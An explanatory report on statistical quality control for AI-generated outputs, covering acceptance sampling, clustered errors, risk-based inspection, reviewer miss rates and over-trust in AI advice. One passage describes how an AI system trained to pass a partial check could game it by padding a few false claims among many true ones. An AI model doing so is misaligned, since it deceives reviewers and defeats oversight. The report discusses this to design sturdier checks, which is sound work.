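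The same procedure limits how many defects get out in the long run. If the inspector removes every defect from failed lots, NIST's formula gives the average released defect rate as the chance of acceptance times the incoming defect rate times the uninspected share of the lot. For the 125-item plan and lots of 10,000, an incoming rate of 1% leads to a released rate of 0.95%. The released rate peaks at about 1.5%, when the incoming rate is a little above 2%, and falls to 0.6% at an incoming rate of 5%, because most of those lots fail and get repaired. This checkpoint can therefore let through more errors from an AI system with a moderate error rate than from one with a high error rate.

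All this depends on repairing the lots that fail. A team using AI may be tempted instead to generate a new lot under the same conditions and sample again. A lot with 5% defects passes the 125-item plan 12% of the time on each attempt, so a team that allows itself ten attempts has about a 73% chance of releasing a lot that defective.

Inspectors can also sample in stages. In double sampling, they accept or reject the batch if a small first sample is clearly good or clearly bad, and take a second sample only if it is neither. In sequential sampling, they decide after each item whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue inspecting. A US military standard that NIST describes includes a rule for switching to a stricter plan when a supplier's quality declines.

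### Sampling labelled data

Factories have long used acceptance sampling, but people who label data for AI models seem to have made little use of it. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) believe their paper, *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, was the first to study it there. When dataset makers check labels at all, they mostly inspect a small sample and report its error rate as a single figure, and they seldom justify the sample's size. If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 100 estimates it only to within about 4 percentage points. A sample of 200 narrows this to 2.75 points.

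They suggest that a team stop estimating the error rate when it only needs to decide whether to release a batch. Dodge and Romig had made the same distinction. They used the number of defects in the sample to decide what the inspector should do next, not to estimate the quality of the lot.

Klie and colleagues compared acceptance sampling with estimating the error rate for batches of 1,000 labels. Under a strict standard, the acceptance plan had to accept 99% of batches with 1% errors and at most 10% of those with 3% errors, while the estimate had to be accurate to within one percentage point. Under a relaxed standard, the plan had to accept 95% of batches with 2% errors and at most 20% of those with 5% errors, and the estimate could be off by two points. Acceptance sampling needed up to 50% fewer inspections when it used a sequential plan capped at the size of an ordinary single sample.

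They then simulated inspections of two public datasets in which other researchers had already counted the errors. In CoNLL 2003, which marks names in sentences, 6.42% of sentences contained an error. IMDB, which labels the sentiment of film reviews, had an error rate of 2.01%. The average numbers of inspections were as follows:

| Dataset and standard | Estimating the error rate | Single sample | Sequential plan with a cap |
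| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 803 | 585 | 92 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 288 | 278 | 98 |
| IMDB, strict | 992 | 682 | 462 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 260 | 305 | 155 |

The sequential plan saves the most inspections on CoNLL 2003 because errors are so frequent that the inspector soon has enough evidence to reject. Under the strict standard, IMDB's error rate falls between the acceptable 1% and the unacceptable 3%, so the inspector takes longer to decide and the verdict varies from one sample to the next. Under the relaxed standard, the ordinary single sample is larger than the sample needed to estimate the error rate, so a single-sample plan doesn't always save inspections.

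The comparison also depends on how precise the estimate must be. Widening the margin of error from one percentage point to two cuts the estimation sample for IMDB from 992 to 260. An estimate also helps users allow for errors, because they know that, say, 2% of the labels are wrong and not only that the batch passed. Acceptance sampling is the better choice when the only need is to decide whether to release the batch.

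These savings come from calculations and simulations, and Klie and colleagues say the method should be tested in real annotation projects. A later paper, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), offers a statistical test for a related question, whether an AI model can replace human annotators. It compares the model with each annotator in turn, using the remaining annotators as the standard and making some allowance for the model being cheaper. If the model does significantly better against at least half of them, the replacement counts as justified. The test only addresses who should label the data, so a team that replaces its annotators on this basis still has to decide whether to release each batch.

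### What a pass is worth

The consumer's risk is the chance that a bad lot passes, which is easy to confuse with the chance that a lot that passed is bad. Even Klie and colleagues at one point wrongly describe the consumer's risk as the chance that an accepted batch has an error rate below the acceptable level.

Users want to know the predictive value of a pass, which is the share of passing lots that are good. Estimating it requires some idea of the lots' quality before the check. Suppose every lot has either 1% defects (good) or 5% (bad) and goes through the 125-item plan. If good and bad lots are equally common, 89% of the lots that pass are good. If nine lots in ten are bad, 46% of those that pass are good, although the plan and both its risks are the same.

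Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, apply this to AI-written texts such as summaries and reports, treating the text as a lot and its claims as the items. Their model has four steps:

1. A text contains N claims. A reviewer checks n of them at random and passes the text only if all n hold up.
2. The text is either reliable, with no false or unsupported claims, or unreliable, with exactly f of them. Before the check, the probability that it is reliable is g.
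3. A reliable text always passes. An unreliable one passes if all f bad claims are among those the reviewer didn't check, which has probability q = C(N − f, n) / C(N, n).
4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text is reliable, given that it passed, is g / (g + (1 − g) × q).

Suppose a reviewer checks five of a text's 10 claims at random. Before the check, the text is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and if it is unreliable, two of its claims are false. The reviewer misses the first false claim with probability 5/10 and then the second with probability 4/9, so the probability q that an unreliable text passes is 2/9, or about 0.22. The predictive value of a pass is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22), or about 0.82.

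If the text grows to 80 claims and nothing else changes, the probability of missing both false claims is 75/80 × 74/79, or about 0.88. The predictive value drops to 0.53, so the reader, who started at 0.5, learns almost nothing from the check.

| Claims in the text | Texts that pass when the reviewer checks five claims | Predictive value of a pass | Claims to check for a value of 0.8 | Claims to check for a value of 0.9 |
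| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 61% | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 78% | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 88% | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 94% | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

The share of texts that pass rises from 61% to 94%, while a pass becomes less informative. To keep the predictive value at 0.8, the reviewer has to check half the claims, however long the text is.

The earlier result that the sample hardly needs to grow with the lot applies when the limit is a defect rate, not a fixed number of defects. At a 1% defect rate, a lot of 10,000 contains 100 defects, and inspecting a few hundred items is enough to find one. But if even two false claims are unacceptable, the sample has to grow with the text, because two claims are harder to find in a longer one. When Bańka and Chudziak let the number of false claims grow with the text, at 20% of the total, the predictive value fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. Inspecting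 a fixed percentage of the output is therefore a poor rule for a dataset that can tolerate a small rate of wrong labels, but it is about right for a report that a couple of invented studies would discredit.

The predictive value to aim for depends on the stakes. If accepting an unreliable text causes a loss L and accepting a reliable one brings a gain V, it makes sense to accept a text that passes when the predictive value is at least L / (V + L). If the loss is four times the gain, the target is 0.8. Checking five claims would then be enough to release the 10-claim text, but not the 20-claim text.

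Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on texts assembled from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of claims that people had labelled as supported or not. For each setting, they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable texts and simulated 20 checks of each. On FEVEROUS, the predictive value in the example above fell from 0.820 to 0.532, almost exactly as the formula predicts. This result was nearly guaranteed because the labels were known and the checks were random. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence about how errors occur in text that an AI system writes.

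They acknowledge this. They assume a reviewer who picks claims at random and never misjudges one, and they treat each claim as either supported or not. In real texts, some claims matter more than others, and errors may cluster. They propose studying real AI-written texts, imperfect reviewers and other ways of choosing claims next.

The starting probability matters too, and they keep it at 0.5 for every length. This probably makes long texts seem more reliable than they are. Suppose an AI system gets 2% of its claims wrong, independently of one another. A 10-claim text then has an 82% chance of being free of errors, and an 80-claim text has a 20% chance. If a reviewer checks five claims and finds no errors, the chance that the rest are also correct is 90% for the short text and 22% for the long one.

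In the model, a writer, or an AI system trained to pass the check, can also game a partial check by surrounding a few false claims with many true ones, so that the reviewer is less likely to pick a false one. Bańka and Chudziak call this padding. They propose checking more claims as texts get longer, or limiting the length of texts.

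## Which outputs to inspect

The sample sizes in the previous section apply only if each inspected item adds separate evidence about the lot. But AI outputs that share an instruction or a source often fail together, so 300 clean items can provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. An inspector who knows where errors tend to occur can find more of them by looking there, but then needs extra calculations to draw conclusions about the rest of the lot.

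### Errors that come in groups

*Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answered questions about sensor data from heating and ventilation equipment. The model read abbreviations such as MAT (mixed air temperature) differently from one session to the next, and often pointed to the wrong component as a result. When one AI agent handled several analyses in a single call, an early error carried over into the later ones, and the report was coherent but wrong.

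If each item in a ten-item list is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the whole list is correct with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If all ten items depend on one reading of the instruction, and that reading is correct with probability 0.9, the list is entirely right 90% of the time and entirely wrong 10% of the time. The average error rate is 10% in both cases, but in the second, checking one item is enough to tell whether the other nine are right. Real outputs mostly fall between these extremes, and Freeman and colleagues didn't measure where theirs fell.

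Survey statisticians have a measure for this called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. If the inspector checks m items from each cluster, it is approximately

1 + (m − 1) × r

where r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. It is 0 if two claims from the same report are no more alike than two claims from different reports, and 1 if every report is either all right or all wrong.

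Suppose an inspector picks ten AI-written reports at random from a large lot, checks 30 claims in each and finds no errors. If r, the correlation between errors in the same report, is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, and the 300 claims give about as much information as 300 / 6.8 ≈ 44 independent ones. Finding no errors in 44 independent claims rules out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 6.6%. With 300 independent claims, that limit would be about 1%.

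| Correlation within a report | Design effect | Independent claims that 300 are worth | Error rates ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 300 | above 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 122 | above 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 44 | above 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 19 | above 14% |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | above 26% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar correction for AI test scores and compares it to a sliding scale that runs from counting each claim separately to counting each report once.

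The inspector can recover most of the lost information by spreading the same 300 checks over more reports. Checking three claims from each of 100 reports gives a design effect of only 1.4. If none of them contains an error, the inspector can rule out error rates above 1.4%. This takes longer, because the inspector has to open 100 reports instead of ten.

Putting the reduced sample size into a formula meant for independent items gives only an approximate limit. Suppose 26% of the reports each have a quarter of their claims wrong, and the other reports have no errors. The correlation is then about 0.2 and the overall error rate is 6.5%. An inspector who picks ten reports will find no errors about 5% of the time, so the 6.6% limit is almost exactly right. But if error rates vary more smoothly between reports (following a beta distribution with the same correlation), the same error-free sample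 rules out overall error rates above about 3.3%.

The inspector also can't estimate r from a clean sample, because it contains no errors to compare, and has to use earlier lots that did contain errors. Published values are a poor substitute because r depends on what each study counted. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four AI models answered 120 prompts five times each. The correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones. That study counted whether the answers named individual people, and errors may cluster more or less than names do.

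Clustered errors make a sample less informative only when the sample includes many claims from the same report. A reviewer who picks 300 claims at random from a batch of thousands of reports will rarely pick two from the same one, so the result holds for that batch however its errors cluster. It doesn't carry over to the next batch, where the system may misread a different instruction.

### Sampling by risk

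In stratified sampling, the inspector divides the lot into groups, or strata, and takes a random sample from each. The samples don't have to be proportional to the strata, so the inspector can check a larger share of the outputs that seem likely to be wrong. To estimate the defect rate of the whole lot, the inspector multiplies the defect rate in each stratum's sample by that stratum's share of the lot and adds the results.

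Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, did this with translations from Pali, the language of Theravada Buddhist scripture. Three AI models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3) each translated 15,493 passages into English, producing 46,479 translations. Few people can check such translations, so which ones they read matters a lot.

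Metzger's initial risk score added up three measures, each on a standardised scale:

- how unusual the Pali passage was, judging by its rare words, its lack of stock formulas and how little it resembled other passages
- how far the translation was from the other two models' translations of the same passage
- how far the translation was from the Pali text

The two distances came from embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Obvious failures, such as two outputs in which Grok kept copying out the Pali, went to the top of the ranking. The ranking did not require an existing human translation.

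Metzger then took the 500 riskiest translations and 500 from each of five other strata. A panel of three AI models judged each one, with a human translation for reference. An error counted as major if it materially changed the meaning, for example by reversing a negation or leaving out essential content.

| Risk ranking | Translations | Judged | Major error rate | Estimated major errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
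| Riskiest 500 | 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 4.6% | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 3.4% | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 1.4% | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 1.8% | 167 |
| All | 46,479 | 3,000 | 2.9% (weighted) | 1,363 |

The panel found 207 major errors in the 3,000 translations, or 6.9%. That figure is far too high for the whole collection, because the riskiest 500 make up a sixth of the sample but only about 1% of the collection. Weighting each stratum by its size in the collection lowers the estimate to 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 3.5%.

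A simple random sample of 3,000 would have given about as precise an estimate but included only about 88 major errors, so stratifying by risk more than doubled the number found in this case.

The ranking is much less useful for deciding what to leave unread. The riskiest 500 translations had by far the highest error rate, but they contained only about a tenth of the estimated major errors. Reading the top 20%, over 9,000 translations, would have caught an estimated 40% of them. Dropping the third measure and relying mainly on how unusual the passage was raised this to 61%. But Metzger chose those weights using the same labels, and the result averaged 55% on passages held back from the tuning.

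The study's main weakness is that AI models supplied the labels. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, checked 500 of them and agreed with 85 of the panel's 117 "major error" labels. The panel missed only six errors that Metzger considered major. This suggests that 2.9% is somewhat too high, but the 500 were mostly difficult cases, so we can't tell from them by how much. Nobody else who reads Pali checked the labels independently.

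The panel's labels also make the study's most impressive result harder to interpret. Metzger had the same three models score each translation from 0 to 100 without showing them the human translation. The worst-scoring 10% of the 3,000 translations contained 81.6% of the major errors the panel identified. Among the 500 translations that Metzger had labelled, the worst-scoring 10% contained only 47.3% of the major errors.

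Part of that drop comes from the size of the review. The smaller set contained 91 major errors, so reviewing 50 translations could have caught at most 55% of them. A fairer measure is how often a translation with a major error scored worse than one without, which was 97% of the time by the panel's labels and 92% by Metzger's. The rate by Metzger's labels fell to 79% when the scores came from models closer in ability to the translators. A team that already uses the best available model to produce its output may have to accept a weaker ranking like this.

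### Using the model's own uncertainty

Many AI models can give a confidence figure with each answer, and a team might send only the doubtful answers to people. The difficulty is deciding how doubtful an answer has to be. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, set the cutoff with a random sample:

1. The AI model labels every item in the dataset and gives each label an uncertainty score.
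2. Experts label a random sample of the items.
3. For each possible cutoff, the team uses the sample to calculate an upper limit on the errors that the AI labels up to that score would bring in, as a share of the whole dataset.
4. The team sets the cutoff at the lowest score where this limit exceeds the error rate it can tolerate. Experts label everything at or above the cutoff, and the AI labels below it stay.

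Suppose a team can tolerate 500 wrong labels in a dataset of 10,000 items, or 5%. If the 4,000 labels that the model is surest of contain 300 errors, that is 3% of the dataset, so the team can raise the cutoff and accept more of the model's labels. The team doesn't know the true number of errors, so it uses the upper limit estimated from the sample.

If the team uses 95% limits, the finished dataset will meet the target in at least 95% of runs. Trying many cutoffs would normally require a correction for multiple testing, but it doesn't here because the number of errors can only grow as the cutoff rises. The procedure therefore misses the target only if the limit is wrong at one cutoff, the first at which the true error rate exceeds the target.

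The guarantee holds even if the AI model is inaccurate or its uncertainty scores are uninformative, though experts have to label more items when the scores are poor. It does require correct expert labels, a random sample and a valid method of calculating the limit. In a test on protein structures, Candès and colleagues used a large-sample approximation for the limit, and the error was 0.367, slightly above the target of 0.36.

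They also tested the method, with a target of 5% errors, on three sets of texts that GPT-4o had labelled. They compared it with a fixed rule under which experts label every text that the model is at least 10% unsure about.

| Task | Errors with AI labels only | Errors with the fixed rule | Errors with the new method (95th percentile) | Expert labels saved by the new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
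| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 14% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 10.1% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 18% |

The fixed rule missed the target on two of the three tasks. It kept only labels for which GPT-4o reported more than 90% confidence, and the published figures imply that between 14% and 17% of those were wrong. The new method met the target every time, but experts still had to label most of the items. The saving on the first task rose from 14% to 42% when the method used both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, choosing for each article the model likely to need less expert help. Both models are old, so the savings may well be different today.

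The 5% applies to the whole dataset, including the labels that experts supplied. On the political bias task, the fixed rule produced a dataset with 3% errors, yet about 17% of the AI labels in it were wrong. Someone who later used just the AI-labelled articles would get a much higher error rate than in the dataset as a whole.

In *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) instead limit the error rate among accepted AI labels. Their method compares each new label's uncertainty with that of labels known to be wrong, and accepts the label only if its uncertainty is unusually low by comparison. On a set of difficult maths problems with a target error rate of 5%, 4.7% of accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.3% under a competing method. The guarantee applies to the average error rate over many runs, so a single run can exceed the target.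 It also assumes that the labelled examples and the new items come from the same source.

### Why part of the sample has to be random

Targeted inspection can find several times as many errors as random inspection. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) tested DistilBERT, a small and fairly old language model, on judging whether sentences were positive or negative. The model got about 141 of the 1,821 sentences in one dataset wrong. With 200 tests, random sampling found 16.7 errors on average, while a method that favoured sentences the model was unsure about found 85.3.

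The second figure overstates how well the method works, because the method could pick the same sentence more than once. With 800 tests, it found 350 errors on average, more than twice as many as the dataset contains. But another method, which never picked a sentence twice, still found 70 errors in 200 tests.

Treating 85.3 errors in 200 tests as an estimate of the error rate would give 43%, when the true rate is under 8%. The usual correction weights each result in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an error in a sentence that was four times as likely to be picked as another counts a quarter as much. Even with a correction, a method that finds more errors doesn't necessarily give a better estimate. Asgari and colleagues compared seven methods, and the one that found 70 errors gave the least accurate estimates.

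Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of selection. If Metzger had examined only the 500 riskiest translations, the sample would have shown a 28% error rate for those and provided no information about the other 45,979, which contained an estimated 1,200 major errors. A risk score also reflects the kinds of error its designer expected, so an inspector who relies on it alone may never see a new kind.

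Suppose a team has a batch of 10,000 labels and time to check 800. It checks the 500 that look riskiest, finds 60 errors and corrects them. It then checks 300 of the other 9,500 at random and finds none, which rules out an error rate above 1% in those 9,500. If the team had spent all 800 checks on the riskiest labels, it would probably have corrected a few more errors, but it couldn't have estimated the error rate in the 9,200 labels it didn't check.

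A targeted search that finds nothing can be good evidence if the team knows how well the search works. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a search that finds a problem in 90% of unsafe AI models and 10% of acceptable ones. This search is nine times as likely to find nothing in an acceptable model as in an unsafe one. If an unsafe model fails on one ordinary test prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000, a team would need about 4,400 clean results from such prompts to get the same strength of evidence. These rates are illustrative, and a team would have to measure its own search's rates on outputs it already knows to be good or bad.

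### When to start a new lot

A sample is a good guide to a lot only if the whole lot was made under the same conditions. Suppose a company switches to a new model version partway through a lot of 10,000 outputs. The old version made 9,000 of them with a 0.5% defect rate, and the new one made 1,000 with a 10% defect rate. The whole lot has a defect rate of 1.45%, and it passes about 89% of the time under the earlier plan, which samples 125 items and allows up to three defects. The new version's outputs would pass about 0.1% of the time if the company inspected them separately under the same plan.

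A new model version, prompt or data source should therefore start a new lot, as should a change to the tools or documents the system can use. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it is also sensible to close each lot after a fixed period, such as a week. A change that can't affect the content, such as a new font in the report, doesn't need a new lot.

Each lot needs its own sample, so splitting the output too finely creates too much inspection work. When it is unclear whether a change matters, the team can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. *Who Gets Named* notes that using the same prompts for every model makes comparisons more precise, because differences between the prompts cancel out. If the new version does worse, its output belongs in a separate lot, but a small comparison can miss a real difference.

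### Tightening and relaxing inspection

The American military sampling standard, MIL-STD-105, adjusts inspection to a supplier's record. Inspection becomes stricter when two out of five consecutive lots fail, and returns to normal when five in a row pass. Only a lot's first inspection counts, so a supplier can't improve its record by resubmitting failed lots. After ten passes in a row with few defects, the inspector may switch to smaller samples if production is steady, but a single failed lot returns inspection to normal.

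For the 125-item plan, stricter inspection means allowing two defects instead of three.

| True defect rate | Lots that pass normal inspection | Lots that pass stricter inspection | Chance that at least two of five lots fail normal inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 96% | 87% | 1% |
| 3% | 48% | 27% | 83% |
| 5% | 12% | 5% | over 99% |

Over five lots, the rule will usually detect a 3% defect rate, and it rarely penalises a system that stays at 1%.

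These rules suit AI output with a few changes. A good record applies only to the conditions that produced it, so a new model version should go back to at least normal inspection, however well the old one did. Only the randomly chosen outputs in each sample should count towards the record. If outputs picked by risk score also counted, a better score would increase the number of defects found and make the system look as if it had got worse.

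Before releasing a lot that passed, the team should also check whether the defects share a cause. Two defects in 125 items are within the limit, but if both come from the same misread instruction, every other output that depends on that instruction is suspect. The team should hold those outputs and check them separately.

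## How often an inspected error is missed

The earlier sample sizes assume that the inspector recognises every defect in the sample. Real checkers, whether people or AI models, miss some defects and flag some sound items. The detection rate is the share of inspected defects that a checker recognises, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. A team needs both rates to know how far to trust a pass.

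### Flags, passes and escapes

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 outputs, 2% are defective. The team checks every output, catching 80% of the defective ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defective | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags, about one in four, are correct. The check rarely flags a sound item, but sound items are so common that the false alarms outnumber the real defects.

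The 40 escapes are 0.43% of the 9,350 outputs that passed, so the predictive value of a pass is about 99.6%. Most of that figure reflects the 98% chance that an output was sound before it was checked. The drop in the defect rate is a more useful measure of the check's effect. The rate fell from 2% to 0.43%, a bit over a fifth of what it was.

If 20% of the lot were defective, the same check would flag 2,000 outputs, and 1,600 of those flags (80%) would now be correct. But 400 of the 8,000 outputs it passed would be defective, so 5% of the released outputs would contain errors.

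### Recovering the true defect rate

The check flagged 6.5% of the lot, which is more than three times the true defect rate. With p for the true defect rate, d for the detection rate and a for the false alarm rate, the flagged share f is

f = p × d + (1 − p) × a

and solving for p gives

p = (f − a) / (d − a)

In the example, p = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%.

The formula is unreliable when defects are rare, because most flags are false alarms and a small error in the false-alarm rate, a, changes the answer a lot. If a team tried its check on 200 outputs it knew to be sound and got ten false alarms, it would estimate a at 5%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 2.7% to 9%. At 2.7% the formula gives a defect rate of 4.9%, and at 9% it gives a negative number.

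If someone follows up every flag and confirms which ones are right, the team no longer needs the false alarm rate. It still needs the detection rate, d, to estimate the total number of defects. Dividing the 160 confirmed defects by 0.8 gives 200. Counting only the confirmed defects would put the defect rate at 1.6%, which is too low.

Missed defects also make a clean sample less convincing. With a defect rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%, each inspected item reveals a defect with probability 0.008. The clean sample needed to rule out a 1% defect rate with 95% confidence therefore grows from 299 items to ln(0.05) / ln(0.992), or about 373. At a detection rate of 50%, it grows to 598.

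This correction assumes that the inspector is equally likely to recognise any defect. If the inspector instead reaches 80% by always recognising four of five equally common kinds of defect and never the fifth, a lot full of defects of the fifth kind will pass however large the sample is.

### What radiologists find

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing where the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, planted 127 errors in 100 emergency reports from a hospital in Guangzhou, with at most two per report. For example, they left out a "no" before "fracture", swapped left and right, or wrote millimetres for centimetres. They kept another 100 reports free of errors. Radiologists had written the original reports, so the study measures how well readers find errors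 in medical text, not how they treat AI drafts.

Twelve radiologists, in two groups, read 100 of these reports, which contained 64 of the planted errors. In the published comparison, two residents found 52% and 53% of the errors, while more senior colleagues found 69% to 94%. The residents found only 25% and 50% of the critical omissions.

The AI model DeepSeek-R1 found 61% of the same errors when it had only instructions. It found 84% when the prompt also included six sample reports, five of which contained the kinds of error it was meant to find.

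The conditions probably favoured the human readers, since they were taking part in an error-detection test and half the reports contained at least one error. Even so, their performance varied so widely that review by a radiologist could mean a detection rate of 50% or of 90%.

### Over-trust in AI advice

AI output is also difficult to review because it already proposes an answer. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to adopt an automated system's advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covering aviation, medicine and the military, that attributed the bias to how people divide their attention.

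In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 physicians in dermatology used CORA, an AI system that looks up medical sources and answers with citations. Each physician answered 16 questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and gave a final answer.

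Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. CORA therefore helped overall, but a reviewer's value depends on what happens when the system is wrong.

In 48 decisions, the physician began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, or 65%. Their view of the citations made a large difference:

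| Physician's view of CORA's citations | Decisions | Kept the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None supported CORA's wrong answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

The groups are small, and the physicians were not randomly assigned to convincing or unconvincing citations. Physicians already persuaded by the wrong answer may have judged its sources more generously. Still, people often ask for citations so that reviewers can catch errors, and in this study physicians missed errors more often when the citation seemed to fit.

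The published counts imply another 44 decisions in which both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, and none of these ended with the right answer. CORA was therefore wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of them, about a third. On their own, they had been right in 48 of the 92, or 52%, compared with 73% of the decisions in which CORA was right. CORA was wrong more often on questions that the physicians also found hard, so a reviewer's general accuracy is a poor predictor of how many of an AI system's mistakes they will catch.

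The physicians in this study also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's. Someone who reviews an AI draft usually starts from the draft, so over-trust may well be worse in ordinary review.

Explaining an AI's recommendations to reviewers doesn't reliably help them catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests AI models as a source of second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of each recommendation didn't prevent this.

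Other results show much lower rates of harm, which can mean that reviewers resist bad advice or just that they seldom get any. In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy got worse after AI help in only 32 observations, or 0.6%, and only 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But that percentage covers all observations, including those where the AI was right and over-trust could do no damage. The comparable figure for CORA is also low, at 23 out of 736, or 3.1%, yet physicians gave up 17 right answers in the 48 decisions where over-trust could do damage.

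### Rare errors and busy reviewers

In a lot with 2% defects, a reviewer reads 49 sound outputs for every defective one. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. It probably affects people reading AI text too, but neither the radiology study nor the CORA study varied how common the errors were, so they can't show how large the effect is. If it lowered the detection rate in the first example from 80% to 60%, escapes would double from 40 to 80.

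Improving an AI system may make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. If so, halving the defect rate would cut the number of missed errors by less than half.

Workload probably also affects how often errors are missed. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) examined stock analysts' reports before and after the data company FactSet added generative AI to its platform in December 2023. Compared with other reports, those citing FactSet began using 26% more information sources, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day.

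A statistical model that received the same information showed no such decline. Xue and colleagues conclude that the analysts lacked the attention to process all the information, not that the information had got worse. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers could see who cited FactSet but not who used its AI, and a poor forecast isn't the same as a missed error. Still, it suggests that a team that doubles its AI output without adding reviewers shouldn't expect to catch the same share of errors as before.

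### Two readers of the same outputs

In the same research project, Xue and colleagues asked two students to independently check 198 outputs from an AI model that had extracted the sources, topics and methods from the analysts' reports. One student judged 157 (79%) fully correct, but the other judged 182 (92%) to be so.

The two students agreed that 145 outputs were fully correct. It follows that the first student found fault with 41 outputs and the second with 16, but that only four were the same. If each had picked that many outputs at random, they would have picked about three of the same ones.

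Most of the disagreements came from ambiguous cases. For example, the AI model filed "COVID impact" as a topic about one company, and a student thought it belonged under the wider economy. The two students seem to have had different ideas of what counted as an error, so their figures don't show that one of them was more observant.

Neither student's detection rate can be calculated until someone decides which of the 53 disputed or faulted outputs are really defective. Xue and colleagues cautiously counted an output as correct only if both students passed it, which gives 73% correct. A team running a checkpoint could instead have a third person decide the disputed cases.

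### Asking one model ten times

AI models can review far more outputs than people can. Because a model may give different verdicts on the same item, teams often run it several times and take the majority verdict. This would work very well if the verdicts were independent of each other.

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven freely downloadable models whether each of 250 answers to reasoning problems was correct. Every model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, which produced 52,500 judgments. At least two people had already labelled each answer, and another resolved disagreements.

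When one model judged the same item repeatedly, its verdicts were strongly correlated. The intraclass correlation r was between 0.50 and 0.93 on the easier of the two problem sets. A set of repeated verdicts therefore gives only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and the same is true of claims from one report.

For Qwen3-32B, the largest model, the correlation between repeated verdicts (r) was 0.717 under the standard prompt. The design effect for ten verdicts was therefore 1 + 9 × 0.717 ≈ 7.45, making them equivalent to 10 / 7.45, or about 1.34, independent verdicts. Twenty would be equivalent to 1.37, and no number of repeats could exceed 1/r, about 1.39. Across all the models and prompts on these problems, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

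A model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misreads an algebraic expression once, it will probably misread it the next nine times. Repeating the question averages out random errors in the model's verdicts, but not the errors caused by the item itself.

Zhang and Martinez also simulated the effect on accuracy, using a reviewer that accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones:

| Correlation between verdicts | Accuracy of one verdict | Accuracy of the majority of ten |
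| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.9 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

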